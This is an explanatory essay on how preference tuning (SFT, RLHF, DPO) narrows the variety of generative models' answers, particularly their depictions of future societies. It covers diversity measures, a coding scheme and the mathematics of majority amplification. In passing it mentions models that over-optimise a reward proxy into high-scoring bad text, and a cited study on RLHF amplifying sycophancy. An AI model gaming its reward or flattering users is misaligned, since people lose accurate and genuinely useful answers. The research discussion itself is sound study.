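# Preference tuning and the range of futures that generative models depict

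## What preference tuning does and what it could narrow

Preference tuning trains a generative model (a program that produces text or images) on judgements of which of two answers is better. Companies use it to turn a program that merely continues text into an assistant that people find useful, and it does this well. It also tends to make the assistant's answers more alike. People ask these assistants for stories, scenarios and pictures of the future, so the futures they see might also become less varied, including in who governs, who owns things, who works and who belongs.

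Suppose someone sends the request "Describe everyday life in 2075" a hundred times to each of two versions of a language model. One is the base model, which has learned only to predict text. The other is an assistant that a company has made from the base model through post-training, meaning all later training. The base model continues the request as if it were the opening of a document. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A hundred runs of the 2075 request might therefore produce more essay questions, a schoolchild's homework, a page of a bleak novel, an advertisement for a housing estate and a fair amount of rambling. The assistant will answer the question nearly every time, in tidy paragraphs, quite possibly describing much the same day in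 much the same city.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found this general pattern in Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers publish the intermediate stages of training. On a story-writing task, an AI judge nearly always preferred the finished assistants' stories to the base model's, but the assistants' stories were more alike in meaning than the base model's.

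A raw count of differences overstates the base model's useful variety, though. The homework and the advertisement are different kinds of document but may still describe the same society, and an automatic measure can count rambling as variety. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among only the correct answers, and how much of the loss of variety remained depended heavily on the task. Depictions of 2075 can't be checked for correctness, so people have to judge which variety is worthwhile.

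### From predicting text to giving preferred answers

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to requests. It then trained the model to imitate such examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using about 13,000 requests. After SFT, the model answers a request instead of continuing its text. SFT can narrow a model by itself, because the model learns to reproduce the range of answers in its examples. That range may be small even when there are many examples. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million, all of which came from two other models.

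Next come the comparisons. Imagine that the model has produced two answers to the 2075 request:

- Answer A: You wake in a solar-powered flat. Your home assistant has planned the day, a driverless car takes you to the office, and in the evening you call your parents by hologram.
- Answer B: Your street owns its machines in common, and nobody on it has an employer. On Tuesdays you look after the neighbours' children. In the evening the street votes on how to share out the spare power.

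A rater comparing two answers may pick A because it reads more smoothly, because it seems likelier, or because B sounds like a manifesto. The data record only the choice, not the reason. Developers then fit a second model, called the reward model, to many thousands of these choices so that it gives any answer a single score for how much raters would like it. A single pair isn't enough to separate the effect of the prose from the effect of details in the depicted future, such as a hologram or an office job. Over many pairs, features that the winning answers share earn higher scores. If the well-written answers also tend to show people who live in private flats and have employers, those details can raise an answer's score along with the good writing.

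Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that score to train the language model. The model answers a new set of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and training too hard on it can produce high-scoring text that reads badly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used the model as it stood after SFT as the reference. Such a penalty protects answer B only to the extent that the model was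 still likely to give it after SFT. Even that protection may not last. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that these methods can amplify a slight majority among raters into a strong preference for the majority's view, for reasons that lie in the training objective itself.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on the pair, making A more probable relative to B, again by comparison with a reference model. Lambert dates DPO's spread among openly released models to late 2023.

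*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift from human raters to language models, which are cheaper and easier to use at scale but are biased towards longer answers, the answer that comes first, and text from their own model family. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 went through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and, at some laboratories, a stage that merges the skills of several specialist models into one. Preference tuning is only one part of this training, so if a released model's futures all look alike, preference tuning is not necessarily the cause. Karouzos and colleagues found that in Olmo 3, SFT reduced variety of meaning more than DPO did on average, and that the size of each loss differed with the training data. In the reasoning version, SFT removed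 62% of the base model's variety and DPO 4%; in the general assistant, the figures were 38% and 23%. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that SFT and reward-based training affect variety in different ways.

Preference tuning is meant to make bad answers rare, so companies have good reason to accept some narrowing. In the InstructGPT study, raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the text supplied, the tuned models invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%). But Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had fitted their models to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. That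 could matter a good deal when a model describes how people ought to live in fifty years, though it may matter little when the model summarises a news article.

### Four places where variety can shrink

Diversity loss is any fall in the variety of a model's answers to the same or similar requests. It is easiest to see when one person repeats one request to one model. Its extreme form is mode collapse, in which one answer or a few have nearly all the probability. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity loss by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 inputs and comparing the answers within each set. They then compared single answers across inputs, to test whether a model's text is alike whatever the request. Compared with SFT, RLHF substantially reduced variety within the sets, and it reduced variety across inputs on some of the measures. The second effect is harder for a user to notice. Somebody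 might ask for a school timetable in 2060, a love story set in 2090 and a plan for a city in 2050, and get three quite different texts that all depict the same society, with leafy streets, driverless cars and high employment.

Switching to another company's model helps only if the companies' models differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared dozens of models' answers to open-ended requests and reported that they were strongly alike, sometimes down to shared phrases. They suggest that the cause may be shared training data, or training one model on text from another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look fairly similar, and that the study had no human answers for comparison. But they accept that answers concentrate. When they had 15 models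 write metaphors about time, four in five of the answers compared time to a river.

The range of futures a population sees can differ from the range each person sees. Suppose ten thousand people each ask a model once about 2075. If the model draws one future at random from twenty for each person, everyone sees only one, but together they see all twenty and can compare them. If it gives everyone the same list of five, each person sees more futures, but the whole population sees only those five. The number of people using each model also matters, since a rare future on a little-used system reaches almost nobody.

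All of this concerns the model's default, which is what it says when the request names no perspective. Dierking and colleagues distinguish the default from steerability, which is how faithfully a model takes up a perspective when told to. An assistant may suggest a recipe with meat by default and switch once it learns that the user is vegan. Similarly, it might describe answer A by default but write a good answer B for anyone who asks for a society without employers. Steerability makes a narrow default much less worrying for people who already have an alternative in mind, but it does little for people who have never come across one, because they do not know what to ask for.

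### What counts as a depicted future

A depicted future is a description, story or image of a later society that a model produces, such as a novel's opening page or an architect's picture of a street in 2060, whether or not anyone offers it as a forecast. It is hard to say how many of these people request. Jiang and colleagues sorted some 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and labelled 22.2% of them hypothetical scenarios, but that category includes much besides the future, and a story about the future could equally fall under creative writing.

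The most relevant part of a depicted future here is its social arrangement, meaning who governs, owns, works, cares for others and belongs. This arrangement can stay the same while everything around it changes. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, asked the image generator DALL-E for Iranian girls outside their school in 2040. The pictures had drones, holographic tablets and greener buildings. The girls still wore hijabs, and the images left out the political and social changes that Iranian schoolgirls had been protesting for. Fazelpour and Magnani call this an informal test, not an audit, and a few pictures from one system can't establish a tendency. But the example shows why counting visible differences would mislead, since a hundred such images could show different technology and still depict the same social arrangement.

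Pictures like these also imply a judgement. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) draws on Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, which are visions of a desirable society that institutions share, perform in public and expect science and technology to deliver. Such visions make a particular distribution of authority look natural. One chatbot answer is hardly an imaginary in that sense, since no institution backs it, but a model that gives the same answer to millions of people could help to spread one.

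### Possible, probable and preferable futures

Futures studies, the field that examines how people think about the future, has long sorted futures into the possible, the probable and the preferable. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) distinguishes possible futures, which might happen, perhaps through knowledge nobody has yet, from probable ones, which are likely to happen, usually because current trends lead there. Preferable futures are those that ought to happen, in the speaker's opinion. Between the possible and the probable is the plausible, which could happen given current knowledge of how the world works. The narrowest class is a single projected future, the continuation of business as usual. These classes nest inside one another, except for the preferable, which can lie anywhere from business as usual to the outlandish. All of them are judgements made in the present,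 and they shift over time, as they did for the Moon landing, which went through most of the categories, from preposterous to projected, before it happened.

A forecast can reasonably be narrow because it describes what is probable. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) contrasts prediction, which for some systems can reasonably give one likely outcome, with foresight, which explores the range of possible futures and discusses which of them people would want. If a hundred people ask a model for the most likely population of Japan in 2035, they should all get about the same estimate and margin of error. But if a planning office asks for twenty ways elder care might work in 2075 and gets twenty versions of the robot nurse, the model has failed at the task, however likely the robot nurse may be. Descriptions of preferable futures should also vary, because people disagree about what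 they want, and a model that always describes the same good society gives one group's answer to everyone.

"Describe everyday life in 2075" could be a request for any of these. Voros observes that the form of a question affects how broadly people think about the future, and this one doesn't specify how broadly to think. It isn't an error for an assistant to reply with the projected future, but the reader may not realise that the reply was a projection, or that the same prompt could have produced a different kind of future.

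### The chain of claims

The worry that preference tuning shrinks people's picture of the future combines four claims:

1. Tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers.
2. The loss reaches the values and social arrangements in those answers, and does not stop at their wording.
3. It reaches depicted futures.
4. It affects the people who see them.

Any of these can be true without the next being true. Tuning might make phrasing more uniform without narrowing the ideas, although the reverse happened in Olmo 3, where vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so while the meanings converged. A model might favor one side on survey questions about values and still write fiction about many kinds of societies. Most of the research concerns output diversity in general, and its findings can't be assumed to apply to depicted futures, for which there is much less direct evidence.

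The third claim is also hard to establish because the cause of the Iranian school pictures is unclear. They came from a finished product and were not compared with pictures from an untuned version. Fazelpour and Magnani list several things that could have produced them: the stories about Iran and about the future that dominate the training data, the preferences of the people involved in tuning, the automatic expansion of a short prompt into a long one, and cautious safeguards that treat new technology as more neutral than political change. Only some of these are part of preference tuning. To isolate their effect, someone would have to give a model the same requests about the future before and after preference tuning.

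Fazelpour and Magnani argue that shared images and stories influence which possibilities people notice and think attainable, and that a few companies' systems now help produce a growing share of those images and stories. They are equally firm that this influence depends on what a person already expects and on the people around her. The same picture of 2040 may discourage one schoolgirl and leave another unmoved, and measuring the pictures alone could not show which girl would be discouraged.

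## How to measure variety in depicted futures

To test whether tuning narrows depicted futures, researchers need to measure how varied a set of answers is, and the result depends heavily on what they compare. Suppose a model writes sixteen stories about 2075. The stories might score as very different in wording and moderately similar in topic, while a person looking at who holds power might find the same political order in fourteen of them.

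Variety within a single kind of difference, such as political order, has three parts: how many categories a set contains, how evenly the items fall among them (balance), and how different the categories are from one another (disparity). Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) use this division in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, drawing on earlier work on ecology, economics and technology. A set of stories with three political orders has poor balance if nearly all the stories show the same one, and little disparity if all three are kinds of parliamentary democracy.

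### Four automatic measures

Researchers usually sample several answers to the same request and compare them with a program. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each request and applied four measures, which together cover most of what the research on tuning reports.

Expectation-Adjusted Distinct n-grams (EAD) measures wording. An n-gram is a run of n words or word pieces, so "the city council" is a 3-gram. The simplest version divides the number of different n-grams in the answers by the total number, but long answers inevitably repeat common words and so score badly. EAD corrects for length. It divides the number of different n-grams, U, by the number to expect from T random draws out of a vocabulary of V items, where T is the total number of n-grams in the answers:

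EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T))

Karouzos and colleagues average the result over runs of one to five words. Any such measure has a weakness, since people can express one idea in many ways. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had people write sets of replies to questions such as "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really". Another included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content, and an n-gram score could not reliably tell such sets apart.

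A program turns each answer into a sentence embedding, a list of several hundred numbers meant to reflect its content, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The SBERT measure, named after a family of these programs, is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is 0 when all the embeddings are identical and close to 1 when the answers have little in common. But embeddings also pick up style. *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a student project by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, warns that a change of style alone can heavily bias the measure, so sixteen stories in the same style might score as less varied than their content is.

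Averaging over pairs also causes problems. Su and colleagues built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, controlling the number, balance and disparity of topics, and then checked whether 21 measures ranked the sets in the right order. Mean distance between embeddings did well on artificial data, but its average correlation with the right order fell by about half on real sentences. They advise against it and prefer Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi Score. They also found that a measure could do poorly with one embedding program and reasonably well with another. All their tests used single sentences, so nobody knows yet whether the same ranking holds for whole stories.

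The third measure is based on disagreement between answers. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, used it to score sets of chat replies by adding 1 for each contradiction, subtracting 1 for each entailment, and adding nothing for a neutral pair. A version that also uses the classifier's confidence had a correlation of 0.62 with whether Tevet and Berant's writers were trying to vary the content of their replies, compared with 0.63 for human raters and 0.34 for an n-gram score. Karouzos and colleagues rescale the measure so that 0 means the answers entail one another, 1 means they are logically independent, and anything higher means they contradict one another on balance.

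That is impressive for short replies, but works of fiction rarely contradict each other. "Queen Ada signed the water law" and "The street assembly passed the water law" concern different invented places, so a classifier might well label them neutral, although one implies a monarchy and the other direct democracy. These classifiers are also trained on single sentences. Karouzos and colleagues therefore pair the sentences of two answers in order and compare each pair, which makes little sense for stories with different plots. They also acknowledge that contradictions may come from incoherence rather than a real range of views.

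Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took from ecology the idea of an effective number. A set with a Vendi Score of 5 is as varied as five items that have nothing in common. The calculation starts from a table of similarities between all n answers, with 1 for identical and 0 for nothing in common. Dividing the table by n and finding its eigenvalues gives n numbers that add up to 1. Each is roughly the share of the set that one independent pattern of similarity accounts for. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

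Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues and 0 ln 0 counts as 0

Suppose there are four stories in two pairs, where the stories within each pair are identical and the pairs have nothing in common. After division by four, the table has 1/4 in every cell that compares stories within a pair and 0 everywhere else. Each pair contributes one eigenvalue of 1/2 and one of 0. The entropy of the eigenvalues is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the score is exp(ln 2) = 2. Four copies of one story would score 1, and four wholly different stories would score 4. Eight stories in four such pairs would double the score to 4 but raise the mean distance only from 0.67 to 0.86.

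The Vendi Score is only as good as the similarities that go into it, though. Suppose an embedding program rates stories from different pairs as 0.8 similar, because all four are tidy English prose about 2075. The eigenvalues become 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the score drops to 1.4 although the stories haven't changed. Karouzos and colleagues compute their Vendi Scores from SBERT similarities, and note that agreement between the two measures therefore isn't independent confirmation. In practice, different ways of judging similarity can give very different results. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports 12.0 effective designs among 73 websites, using a variant of the score that gives more weight to common types. Sorting the same websites into six archetypes, and counting each leftover site as its own type, gave 6.0 on the equivalent formula.

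### Counting only acceptable answers

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that even a random set of sentences can look diverse in form and content. Quality-filtered diversity therefore counts variety only among acceptable answers. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), Shypula, Li and colleagues calculate one version by dividing the number of different acceptable answers by the total number of answers sampled.

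Filtering out unacceptable answers can change which model appears more varied. Suppose a base model gives sixteen different answers to the 2075 request, only four of which describe a society, while a tuned model gives sixteen acceptable answers of six kinds. The base model has more kinds before filtering (sixteen to six) but fewer after (four to six), even though its acceptable answers never repeat and the tuned model's often do. Four answers also have fewer chances to repeat than sixteen, so Shypula and colleagues compare pairs when the number of acceptable answers differs. They found this pattern in computer programs, where preference-tuned models repeated themselves more among working programs but produced so many more of them that they still showed more variety overall. The number of acceptable kinds matters to someone who wants usable futures from sixteen attempts, but anyone asking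 whether tuning narrowed the model's ideas should also look at repetition.

Stories can't be run like programs, so Shypula and colleagues had a language model score the quality of creative writing. If such a judge gives the street without employers a low score because it reads like a manifesto, the filter removes the kind of future whose loss it should help detect. It would be safer to check only that the answer is coherent and depicts a later society, not whether that society is likely or attractive. Human raters need a similar precaution. Tevet and Berant noticed in pilot tests that people gave low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets, so they had raters judge quality separately first and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity.

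### Different stories, same society

The distance between two stories' embeddings may not reflect how much their political orders differ. In one story, Amina repairs lifts inside the sea wall at Lagos, and the firm that owns the wall employs her, houses her and sets the curfew. In another, Tomás tends a greenhouse on Mars under the same terms from a mining consortium. A private employer governs in both, but an embedding program may well place the stories far apart because the names, places, machines and probably the vocabulary differ. If Amina's story moved to a Lagos where the residents own the wall and elect the repair crew, the political order would change, but most of the words could stay and the embedding might hardly move.

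Stories in general are hard to compare using embeddings. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, collected about a thousand sets of three plot summaries and asked which of two was closer to the third in its events, outcomes and themes. In their training example, Anna loses her purse and Dan returns it. The closer match is a story in which a stranger finds and returns a man's engagement ring, not one in which a man loses his backpack and finds it himself. A common embedding program chose correctly 58.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the best embedding system reached 72%. The test was unusually hard because the organisers had kept only cases on which two language models disagreed. Human readers didn't agree very well either (0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The winning embedding system first reduced each story to its course of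 events and embedded only that.

Researchers have also had language models compare plots directly. *Echoes in AI* (2025) and *CreativeInstruct* (2026) both report closer agreement with human judgements than standard measures achieve. *CreativeInstruct* treats each story as a network of events and estimates how many changes would turn one network into another. These methods are better suited to fiction, but they can't settle how varied the depicted futures are. Hatzel and colleagues deliberately set aside names, objects and settings, and in a story about 2075 the political order is often part of the setting. Two stories about a lost purse can have similar plots but take place under different governments, and stories with different plots, such as a burglary and a love affair, can take place under the same one.

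### A coding scheme for depicted futures

The more direct method is to read each answer and record what society it shows. A workable scheme needs at least these seven features:

| Feature | Question for the reader | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Who makes binding decisions, and who has no say? | elected government, single ruler, company, direct vote, AI system |
| Ownership | Who owns homes, land and machines? | individuals, firms, the state, members in common |
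| Work | Who works, and on what terms? | employees, self-employed people, conscripts, volunteers, hardly anyone |
| Family | Who lives together, and who cares for the young and old? | couples, wider kin, neighbours, paid staff, machines |
| Technology | Which technology matters, and who controls it? | household devices, surveillance, energy, medicine; user, firm or state |
| How change happens | What brought this society about? | invention, economic growth, election, protest, war, disaster |
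| Who acts | Whose decisions drive events? | a lone hero, officials, firms, a movement, machines |

Every row also needs the code "not shown". In the earlier comparison, the answer about the solar-powered flat shows an office job and parents who live elsewhere, but not who governs or who owns anything. The answer about the street that owns its machines in common shows government by vote, shared ownership, work without employers and care by neighbours. Neither explains how its society came about. If a model's futures nearly always leave out how change happens, that is a finding, and a distance between embeddings could not reveal it.

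Jim Dator's four archetypes, from futures studies, can be used to classify the overall direction of a story. Ackerman (2025), in *The Workflow as Medium*, summarises them as growth (continued expansion), collapse (the breakdown of society), discipline (control in the face of scarcity) and transformation (a fundamental change in values). They are quick to apply and would show if a model wrote only growth stories. They can't replace the seven features, because growth may take place in a democracy, a dictatorship or a company-owned town.

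Coding the answers takes judgement, so at least two people should code each one without knowing which model wrote it. Hatzel and colleagues' readers agreed moderately on which story was closer but hardly better than chance on which aspects had decided it, which suggests that every code needs a precise rule with examples. The researchers should also fix the categories before they see the results, because merging "elected government" with "direct vote" makes a model look narrower, and splitting monarchies by type makes it look broader. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) takes a similar precaution by naming a set of automatic measures in advance. Finally, the researchers should count each feature separately. Seven features with four codes each allow 16,384 combinations, so if whole combinations were counted, almost any sixteen stories would count as sixteen different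 societies.

Now suppose that the sixteen stories about 2075 get these codes for government: fourteen show an elected government, one a monarchy and one rule by a company. The shares are 14/16, 1/16 and 1/16, and their entropy is

−(14/16 ln 14/16 + 1/16 ln 1/16 + 1/16 ln 1/16) ≈ 0.12 + 0.17 + 0.17 ≈ 0.46 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy computed with natural logarithms. The exponential of 0.46 is about 1.6, so the set has about 1.6 effective political orders, although three are present. An even split among the three would give 3. The Vendi Score would also be 1.6 if two stories counted as identical when they share an order and as completely different when they don't. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains that ecologists' effective numbers ignore similarity between categories. The Vendi Score can take it into account, for example by treating a monarchy and a dictatorship as partly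 similar.

The number of orders present and the largest share are worth reporting alongside the effective number, since a reader might care most about whether an alternative ever appears. Sixteen stories are too few to settle that. If a model shows some order 5% of the time, a sample of sixteen has about a 44% chance of missing it, compared with less than 1% for a sample of a hundred.

### Varied compared with what?

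Researchers need a standard of comparison to tell whether an effective number of 1.6 reflects a loss of variety, and their choice of standard determines which question they answer.

The base model is the right standard for measuring what later training changed, but its futures reflect whatever its training text contained, so they aren't a neutral picture of what is possible. Sampling settings also affect how varied the futures are. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 (a lower temperature favours likelier words), although the base model's makers recommend 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison cleaner, but it may understate how varied the base model is in normal use.

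Comparing models with human writers tests whether a reader would meet more kinds of society in stories by people. The result depends heavily on which people are chosen and how much help the model gets. Ghods and colleagues compared models with writers on Reddit and reported that the gap in diversity disappeared once the models had a little context to start from, though they caution that this may reflect flaws in the measures more than homogenisation in general. It also matters whether sixteen human stories come from sixteen authors or one, since a single author would probably repeat herself too.

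Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot might compare its output with the results of a web search, the standard Wright and colleagues used in a study that Karouzos and colleagues cite. Comparing the model's futures with a survey distribution shows whether they match what a population expects or what it wants, which need separate surveys. By this standard, a future that 2% of people want should be rare. An even spread across the options suits the planning office that asked for twenty ways to organise elder care and wants to see every option. But this standard depends entirely on how someone drew up the list of options, and it gives feudalism as much space as democracy.

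The same sixteen stories can pass one of these tests and fail another. Their 1.6 effective orders would be a clear loss of variety if the base model's stories had 2.5, but more variety than there is in what the public wants if 95% of people wanted an elected government.

Comparing effective numbers is also not enough, because a model could keep the same spread and still lose a viewpoint. If the base model had written fourteen monarchies and tuning replaced them with fourteen democracies, both sets would score 1.6. Karouzos and colleagues similarly distinguish distributional diversity, which is statistical spread, from representational diversity, which is the presence of different perspectives, and they say that their measures capture only the first. To find out which futures have disappeared, researchers have to compare each political order's share with its share in the chosen standard.

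## Why optimising for preferences concentrates a model's answers

RLHF sets the model an exact mathematical goal, and under common settings a model that reached this goal perfectly would give almost the same answer every time. Collecting more comparisons or improving the training algorithm would therefore not necessarily prevent the loss of diversity.

### The objective and its solution

For any given request, RLHF searches for the model π that maximises

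E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r over the answers y that the model gives. The second is the KL penalty, where π_ref is the reference model and the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own answers. A small coefficient β means a weak penalty. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), β is instead the strength of optimisation, the inverse of its meaning here. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) writes this inverse as λ.

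The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal model, π*, gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Combining both terms of the objective into one average gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that people should therefore think of this training as matching a target distribution. DPO has the same target.

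Z cancels out in a comparison of two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

So the odds after tuning are the starting odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap.

### Why a perfect solution can lack variety

The reward model scores one answer at a time, so a hundred copies of the highest-scoring answer average a higher score than a hundred different answers that are nearly as good. Only the KL penalty counteracts this. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) splits the penalty into two parts. One favours answers that are likely under the reference model, and the other favours a wide spread of answers. The penalty's weight, β, multiplies both, so lowering it to let the model move further from the reference model also weakens the incentive for variety.

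GX-Chen and colleagues calculate how strong the concentration can be. If two answers have the same starting probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer are e^100 to 1, or about 2.7 × 10^43 to 1, at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The other answer would almost never appear, although its reward is only slightly lower.

If two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so their odds stay where they started, whatever the value of β. An answer that began 15 times as likely as another equally good one remains 15 times as likely in the perfect solution. This matters most for tasks that a program marks right or wrong, where all correct answers earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, on such tasks, a model that repeats one correct answer scores exactly as well as a model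 that keeps the full range of them. The KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of keeping the full range, but in the same proportions as the reference model.

When rewards and starting probabilities both differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues built a toy example with 100 possible outputs and two good regions. The first region had a reward of 0.75 and the second a reward of 1, but the first was nearly seven times as likely at the start. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. Consistent with this, the first region was more likely in their simulation at β = 0.15, and the second at 0.10. At 0.01, the formula makes the second region about ten billion times as likely as the first. Some values of β preserve variety, but a developer would have to know the rewards and starting probabilities to find them, and the right value for one pair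 of answers would be wrong for another.

### Why forward KL doesn't fix this by itself

The value of a KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Standard RLHF uses the reverse form, KL(π ‖ π_ref), rather than the forward form, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Many researchers associate reverse KL with settling on one peak of a distribution and forward KL with covering all its peaks, which suggests that switching to the forward form would preserve variety.

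GX-Chen and colleagues trace this belief to cases where the model is too simple for its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks under either form. The shape of the target then matters more, and with a forward penalty the target is

π*(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is whatever number above the highest reward makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with a higher reward has a smaller denominator and so a larger share, and answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds, as before. In the earlier example, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, this formula gives the better answer 99.5%. Odds of 200 to 1 are far milder than e^100 to 1, but someone who asked for twenty futures would still most likely see the same one twenty times.

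### How a slim majority takes over

Take the two futures from earlier, the solar-powered flat (A) and the street that owns its machines in common (B), and treat each as a single answer. Suppose that the reference model is equally likely to give either, and that raters split 55 to 45 in favour of A. Developers usually turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

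P(raters prefer A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20, reproduces the raters' 55 to 45 split between futures A and B. At β = 1, the odds after tuning are exp(0.20), or 55 to 45, so the model describes each future as often as raters chose it. At β = 0.05, dividing the gap by β makes it 20 times as large. The odds become exp(4.0), or about 55 to 1, so the model describes A about 98% of the time and B about 2%.

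Dividing the gap by β is equivalent to raising the raters' odds to the power 1/β, as Slocum and colleagues prove for both RLHF and DPO. They put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table shows A's share in the perfect solution when both futures start out equally likely.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
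| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The reward model in this example records exactly how many raters prefer each future, yet the future preferred by the minority still disappears from the model's answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) made this point in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, against earlier explanations that blamed poor reward models. They call the extreme case preference collapse. They note that without a KL penalty, a majority of 51 to 49 is enough to make the model depict only the majority's preferred future.

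Xiao and colleagues also show that β = 1 matches the raters' preferences only if the reference model starts out giving both answers equal probability. If it gave A nine times in ten, the tuned model would give A about 92% of the time at β = 1, although only 55% of raters preferred it. Real reference models are far from even. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two language models, the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. They suspect that this is partly due to length, since every extra word multiplies an answer's probability by another fraction. Replacing the KL divergence with another member of the same mathematical family doesn't remove the bias from the reference model.

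How much the amplification matters depends on why the raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree with each other 37% of the time in one widely used set of comparisons, and much of this may be random error. When disagreement is due to error, sharpening works like a majority vote and corrects mistakes. Sharpening is much harder to defend when people want different things. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the four answers were equally likely before tuning, then at β = 0.1 the tuned model would choose the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. If the same thing happened in the model's stories about 2075, they would present one side of a current political argument as what happened.

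### Typicality bias

Majority amplification needs some difference in reward to work on. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), better known for the prompting method in its title, proposes a source of such differences that would consistently favour the familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters share this tendency, the reward has two parts:

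r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and log π_ref(y) stands in for how typical the text is, since a model trained to predict text gives familiar wording a higher probability. The weight α measures the bias. Putting this reward into the solution adds a factor of exp(α log π_ref(y)/β), which is the same as π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref(y) that was there already gives

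π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the power matters. Any α above zero makes the power greater than 1, so common answers gain on rare ones. Without the bias, equally good answers would at least have kept their starting odds.

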